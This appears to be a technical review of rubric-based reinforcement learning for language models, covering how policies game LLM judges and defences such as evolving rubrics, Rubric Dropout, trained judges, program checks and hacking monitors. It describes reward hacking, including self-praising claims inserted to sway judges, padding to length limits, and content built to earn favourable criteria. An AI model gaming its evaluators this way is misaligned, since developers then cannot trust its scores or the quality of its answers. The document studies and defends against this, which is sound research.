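Pointwise scoring under GRPO wouldn't correct this mistake either, since all the answers lose the same points, but the developer could see the average score fall. With a random anchor from the same group, the average margin stays near zero whether the policy is getting better or worse, because one answer's win is another's loss. A developer who trains this way needs a fixed reference, such as answers saved before training, to tell whether the policy is improving. Even then, a rising win rate shows only that the judge prefers the new answers to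 the reference.

### Does it help to compare criterion by criterion?

In principle, criteria should make a comparison harder to game. *Open Rubric System* bases its criteria on differences in substance, so a confident tone should count only if the guideline gives a reason to count it. The judge also can't simply name a preferred answer, and an answer that fails a requirement checked by a program can lose its entire reward. Developers can read the verdicts to see which criterion a suspicious answer won on.

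This may not be enough. In the formatting tests by Tripathi and colleagues, the prompt told the judges to check the formatting instructions one by one and to ignore length, but they still favoured assertive answers when comparing two. An attractive style could affect the verdict on each criterion, just as a lecturer's warmth affected students' opinions of his accent.

Adding up wins can also create circles that weren't there before. Take three answers to the ibuprofen question and three equally weighted criteria:

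| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Pairwise comparisons can form a cycle even when the judge is consistent on every criterion. Suppose answer A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Each answer then loses to another by two criteria to one, which is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. Recording the size of each difference, as OpenRS does on a scale from −2 to +2, can remove this cycle. But OpenRS also changes the criteria and weights from pair to pair, which can create new cycles.

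Writing the criteria after seeing the answers may give the policy another way to game the judge. If an answer includes an unnecessary paragraph about how the kidneys handle salt, a rubric fixed in advance gives that paragraph no credit unless a criterion covers it. But a judge that builds the rubric from differences between the answers may turn the paragraph into a criterion such as "explains the mechanism", which the longer answer then wins. A policy could learn to add material that generates favourable criteria. The guideline could tell the judge to ignore irrelevant additions, but the judge would still have to recognize them.

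It is unclear how often a policy would learn this. Mahmoud et al. and CHERRL measured exploitation with judges that scored one answer at a time. The training results for OpenRS are benchmark scores for the finished policy, which can rise even if many of the individual wins are undeserved.

A comparable test could pair the policy's answers with a fixed set from the starting model and save the judge's criteria for each pair. At every checkpoint, an independent panel would apply the same criteria to the same pairs, and the researchers would count the policy's new wins that the whole panel rejected. This would catch a judge that misapplied its criteria, but it would miss the paragraph about kidneys, because the panel would agree that the longer answer explains the mechanism better. To catch that, someone, preferably a pharmacist, would also have to compare the answers without seeing the criteria.

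## Which defences reduce gaming?

A policy can receive undeserved reward because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric is missing one. Few defences help with both problems. Researchers have tried changing the criteria, the scoring and the judge, and have looked for ways to detect when a run has gone wrong.

### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written before training can't penalise a habit that nobody foresaw. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, therefore kept revising the rubrics while they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports. Their method works as follows:

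1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and a language model writes a few criteria based on the results. These stay in the rubric throughout.
2. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's answers to a question, along with the pages the policy found. It then writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones reward strengths that the rubric doesn't cover yet, and negative ones penalise clear faults.
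3. GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers against the old and new criteria, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. A program deletes any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the rest by how much their scores vary and keeps only the top few.

OnlineRubrics also adds criteria during training, but its rubric writer has no retrieved pages to check facts against. The negative criteria can catch exploits such as copying sources word for word, which makes a report's citations look very accurate.

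In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (having a model look things up before it answers). The starting rubric's only criterion was that the survey mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers turned into Python code. When the rubric could change, it gained criteria against irrelevant code, and code became rarer than in a run with the fixed rubric. However, a rubric with only one criterion is very easy to improve.

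In full-scale training, leaving out the added criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. The gain from these criteria is useful but a small part of the total from reinforcement learning, which raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Shao and colleagues didn't count how often the policy exploited its judge in the full runs, so the gain may partly reflect better criteria about content rather than less gaming. They warn that the runs with the highest training reward didn't always do best on the benchmarks, and suspect some policies had learned the training judge's preferences.

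Searching before writing the rubric also made the criteria harder to satisfy with a vague answer. After a search, 56% of the criteria a model wrote stated a specific fact, compared with 22% of those it wrote from memory. A lenient judge can credit any mention of benchmarks under the criterion "Discusses benchmarks", but has less discretion when the criterion names the benchmarks. When the rubrics stayed fixed for 500 training steps, the search-based ones led to an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for those written from memory.

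Deleting criteria that no longer separate the answers can remove ones that are needed later. For example, once no answer contains Python code, the criterion against code is deleted, and GPT-4.1 has to detect the problem again if code reappears.

### Telling excellent answers apart

Rubric writers can also improve the criteria before training starts. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rubrics should focus on separating excellent answers from very good ones, because mistakes in scoring the best answers do the most harm.

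Their argument starts from the usual training goal, which is to raise the reward while penalising drift from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that an answer's true quality is its rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The reward also ranks the answers from 0 to 1, but it may put them in the wrong order. The trained policy then beats the starting model with probability

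win rate = ∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

where both integrals run from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true quality of the answer that the reward ranks at u. The exponential gives highly ranked answers nearly all the weight. With β = 0.1, a perfect reward produces a win rate of 90%. If the reward has the worst half of the answers in reverse order, the win rate is still 89.8%. If it has the best half in reverse order, the win rate falls to 60%. The policy drifts equally far from the starting model in all three cases.

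However, the weight depends on an answer's score, not its quality. In the example with the worst half reversed, bad answers change places only with other bad answers, so none reaches the top. But a judge that gives full marks to an answer with no substance and plenty of self-praise puts a very bad answer at the top, where the formula predicts the most damage. The argument therefore supports checking the highest-scoring answers, whether or not they are good.

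Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt and use it to score a pool of answers from other models. GPT-4.1 then compared the two highest-scoring answers, looked for differences that the rubric missed, and revised the rubric. Each repetition compares whichever two answers score highest under the new rubric. In one example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the revised rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer recommended.

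They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model with these rubrics. The "good" answers in the table came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "excellent" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the varied ones from a wider set of strong models. For the win rates, GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of a stronger, finished Qwen model of the same size and picked the better one overall. The last column shows how often the rubric matched GPT-4.1's choice between two answers from that finished model, with ties counted as errors.

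| Answers used to revise the rubric | Win rate on medical prompts | HealthBench | Agreement on strong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1% | 42.2% |
| One pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| Four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 33.5% | 49.2% |
| Four pairs of varied, excellent answers | 34.4% | 35.1% | 47.9% |

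One pair of excellent answers helped more than one pair of good answers, as the theory predicts. Four pairs of excellent answers helped even more, but no run used four pairs of good answers, so some of that gain may come from the extra revision. The varied answers produced the best policy despite slightly lower agreement on strong answers, which suggests that accuracy on strong answers doesn't fully explain the improvement. The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the win rates, so that differences in taste between writer and judge wouldn't affect the results. The HealthBench scores are a more independent check because physicians wrote those criteria.

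In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics soon peaked and then got worse quickly. Policies trained on the revised rubrics also got worse, but much later.

The revisions probably help with judge errors too. GPT-4.1 split complicated criteria into parts more often when it compared excellent answers than when it compared good ones, and in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, false credit came most often from criteria that an answer only half met. But only 6.6% of the revisions introduced penalties or prohibitions, and good answers prompted these more often than excellent ones did. A revised rubric may therefore still reward content much more than it penalises faults.

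### Scoring with a random part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout, published by Yang and colleagues at Scale AI in August 2026, leaves the criteria unchanged but uses only some of them at a time. In their medical run without any defence, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while its score from the weaker judge that supplied the reward kept rising, to 72%. Both judges graded the model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical prompts that it hadn't trained on.

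With dropout, a program ignores a random subset of the criteria, about 30% or 50%, each time it calculates rewards, but always keeps at least three. It drops the same criteria for all 16 answers to a prompt, since otherwise an answer might win only because its hardest criterion was dropped. The judge still checks the full rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra judging.

The intended effect is to make a trick that satisfies one criterion a less dependable source of reward. Let cₖ be the number of points by which an answer beats its group's average on criterion k. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the variance of the answer's total lead is

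f(1 − f) × (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

For example, two answers might each lead by 4 points on the full rubric, one through a single criterion and the other through 1 point on each of four. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 point for the second. The noisier signal should be harder to learn from, though Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

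The same noise affects any criterion that matters a lot on its own. Dropping one of the four criteria in the original ibuprofen rubric at random removes the penalty for a false dose a quarter of the time, and the answer with the wrong dose then wins. A developer could exempt such criteria from dropout, though the experiments didn't test this.

The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

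| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average over steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average over steps 400–600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping about half the criteria raised the score by 7 points late in the science run, but most of the decline remained. Between its peak and step 600, the score fell by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 points with it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a much better model than either dropout run produced by the end, so dropout is most useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is.

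The gains on science were largest for criteria that require analysis. At step 600, the undefended policy met 41.9% of the criteria that required a comparison, and the policy trained with 50% dropout met 55.9%. By then, every answer from the undefended policy ran to the length limit, with repeated headings and placeholder lists. Even with dropout, the cheaper judge was far too generous. Late in training, it gave credit that the stronger judge rejected on 29.5% of science criteria, down from 37.3%.

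Results were less regular for smaller models. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 50% dropout worked better in medicine and 30% worked better in science. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping 60% of the medical criteria worked slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the answer properly. Each setting was run only once, so a one-point difference may be due to chance.

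Six hundred steps covered the training prompts only about 1.3 times, so the policy can't have been trained on many different versions of any one prompt's rubric. If dropout works by making shortcuts unreliable, it probably does so through generic criteria such as "well organised", which recur across thousands of prompts.

Randomly dropping criteria is less effective when some are near-duplicates. Suppose a rubric contains both "warns of raised blood pressure" and "mentions the effect on blood pressure". If each criterion is dropped independently half the time, both are dropped together only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one still rewards the same sentence. Yang and colleagues grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which removes both half the time. This raised the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

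POW3R takes the opposite approach and gives more weight to criteria on which a policy's answers differ. It averaged 27.0 late in the medical run, below the 28.2 without any defence. DR Tulu's program also favours criteria that separate the answers, but it keeps adding new criteria to its rubrics. Concentrating the reward on such criteria may be more dangerous when the rubric never changes.

### Making the judge harder to fool

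Some exploits are crude. In *AdvancedIF*, a Meta project on following complicated instructions, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their policy added claims to its answers, such as "all instructions are followed", that served only to sway the judge.

As part of their remedy, they trained a better judge. They started with Llama 4 Maverick and taught it to imitate people's verdicts and explanations on about 5,000 prompts. Then they used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, rewarding the judge for the share of its verdicts that matched the human ones. Its agreement with people rose from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.656 after imitation and 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training.

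They also added two criteria to every rubric. One checks that the answer has no odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and the other checks that the last sentence isn't cut off. The policy earned a reward only if it met every criterion, including these two.

He and colleagues report that the extra criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. They describe what changed and give examples, but don't report how often the policy cheated with and without each defence. The policy's score on their own benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1, but that is the effect of the whole training method.

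They did measure the effect of the all-or-nothing reward. The policy scored 58.1 with it and 53.6 when rewarded for the fraction of criteria it met. The paper reports 55.7 for an even mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores it lists for the mixture average 52.8. The benchmark also counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, so it favours a policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward.

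A developer can also give the judge less to decide. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a May 2026 paper from Huawei, does this for questions about images with a method called RLR3. If a criterion depends on a value that a program can compare, such as a number, a time or a position in the picture, a language model only extracts that value from the answer. The model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy that by mistake. A program then compares the extracted value with the correct one. For the ibuprofen question, the model would report the daily limit given in the answer, and the program would check whether that limit exceeds 1,200 mg.

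Criteria that need interpretation still go to a judge. The judge sees a written reference but not the image, because if it saw the image, it might work out the answer itself and give credit for something the policy never wrote. The same mistake accounted for about a third of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

The Huawei team tested these precautions on 1,000 deliberately bad answers, 250 of each kind. The table shows how often the judging system wrongly gave credit:

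| Kind of bad answer | Full method | Judge sees the image | Nothing hidden | No program checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning without a final answer | 11.5% | 14.1% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 18.7% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers stayed between 94.6% and 95.3% in all four versions, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no reason to hide anything. The reductions are modest, and 18% of the hostile answers still earned undeserved credit, but the reductions still matter because a policy can repeat a successful trick thousands of times. A language model wrote the hostile answers, so a policy in training might find different ones.

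Policies trained with the full method averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 image benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for policies rewarded only for a correct final answer. Most of these benchmarks have definite answers, so the gain probably isn't due to pleasing a rubric judge. But the method also changes how criteria are combined, so the comparison doesn't show how much the program checks contributed.

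Programs could check about 61% of the criteria in the data the team used to train its judge. The share would probably be much lower for medical advice or essays.

### Noticing when to stop

Several of these defences only delay a decline, so developers need to know when it has begun. They can tell from exploitation rates, but measuring those takes a panel of expensive judges. Mahmoud and colleagues found a substitute that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap.

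At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds these answers with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average of [log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt and rubric)] / number of tokens

Suppose a policy gives an answer an average log-probability of −0.9 per token with the rubric and −1.3 without it. The gap is −0.4, so each token is on average about two thirds as probable without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes when it can read the rubric.

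In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. A high correlation is easier to get when both measures rise for most of training, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. With the weak judge, the gap was closest to zero in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The judge's own scores did not indicate this peak. The same pattern appeared with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. A hundred steps is a wide margin in a run of about 450, but the panel's score changed slowly around its peak, so stopping slightly early or late would have made little difference to it.

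The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning what its rubrics require, but not which trick it has learned instead. For their CHERRL experiments, Wang and colleagues built an agent to look for the trick. It reads the training log, which contains the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but no information about the bias the researchers planted in the judge. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, and writes code to measure it. It then narrows down the training step at which the habit began to spread.

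In the six runs where hacking occurred, the better of two versions of the agent estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. It was far off only once, by 82 steps, on the three-part format, which spread so slowly that its starting point was unclear. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by an average of 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model it used. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, perhaps because they never compared early answers with late ones.

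All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias. The agent has to compare late answers with early ones, so it is better suited to choosing which checkpoint to keep than to preventing hacking.

### What would catch a missing criterion?

Rubric Dropout, a better judge and program checks mainly address judge error. None of them adds a criterion, so they can't help if the ibuprofen rubric has no criterion for doses and the policy starts to give wrong ones.

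The self-internalization gap would probably not reveal the problem either, because it measures progress towards the existing rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric. CHERRL's agent might notice that doses had become more common, but its tests involved faults in the judge, not omissions from the rubric.

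*Chasing the Tail* and *DR Tulu* add criteria. Win rates rose in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that their revised rubrics captured more of what a judge values in an answer. But comparing two excellent answers won't reveal a mistake that only a weaker policy makes, such as giving the wrong dose, because both answers will probably give the right dose or none.

DR Tulu's method has a better chance of catching a wrong dose, because GPT-4.1 reads the policy's own answers and can check them against retrieved pages. But like any comparison within a group, it misses a wrong dose that all the answers share. To catch it, GPT-4.1 would need a correct answer from outside the group, written by a stronger model or a pharmacist.
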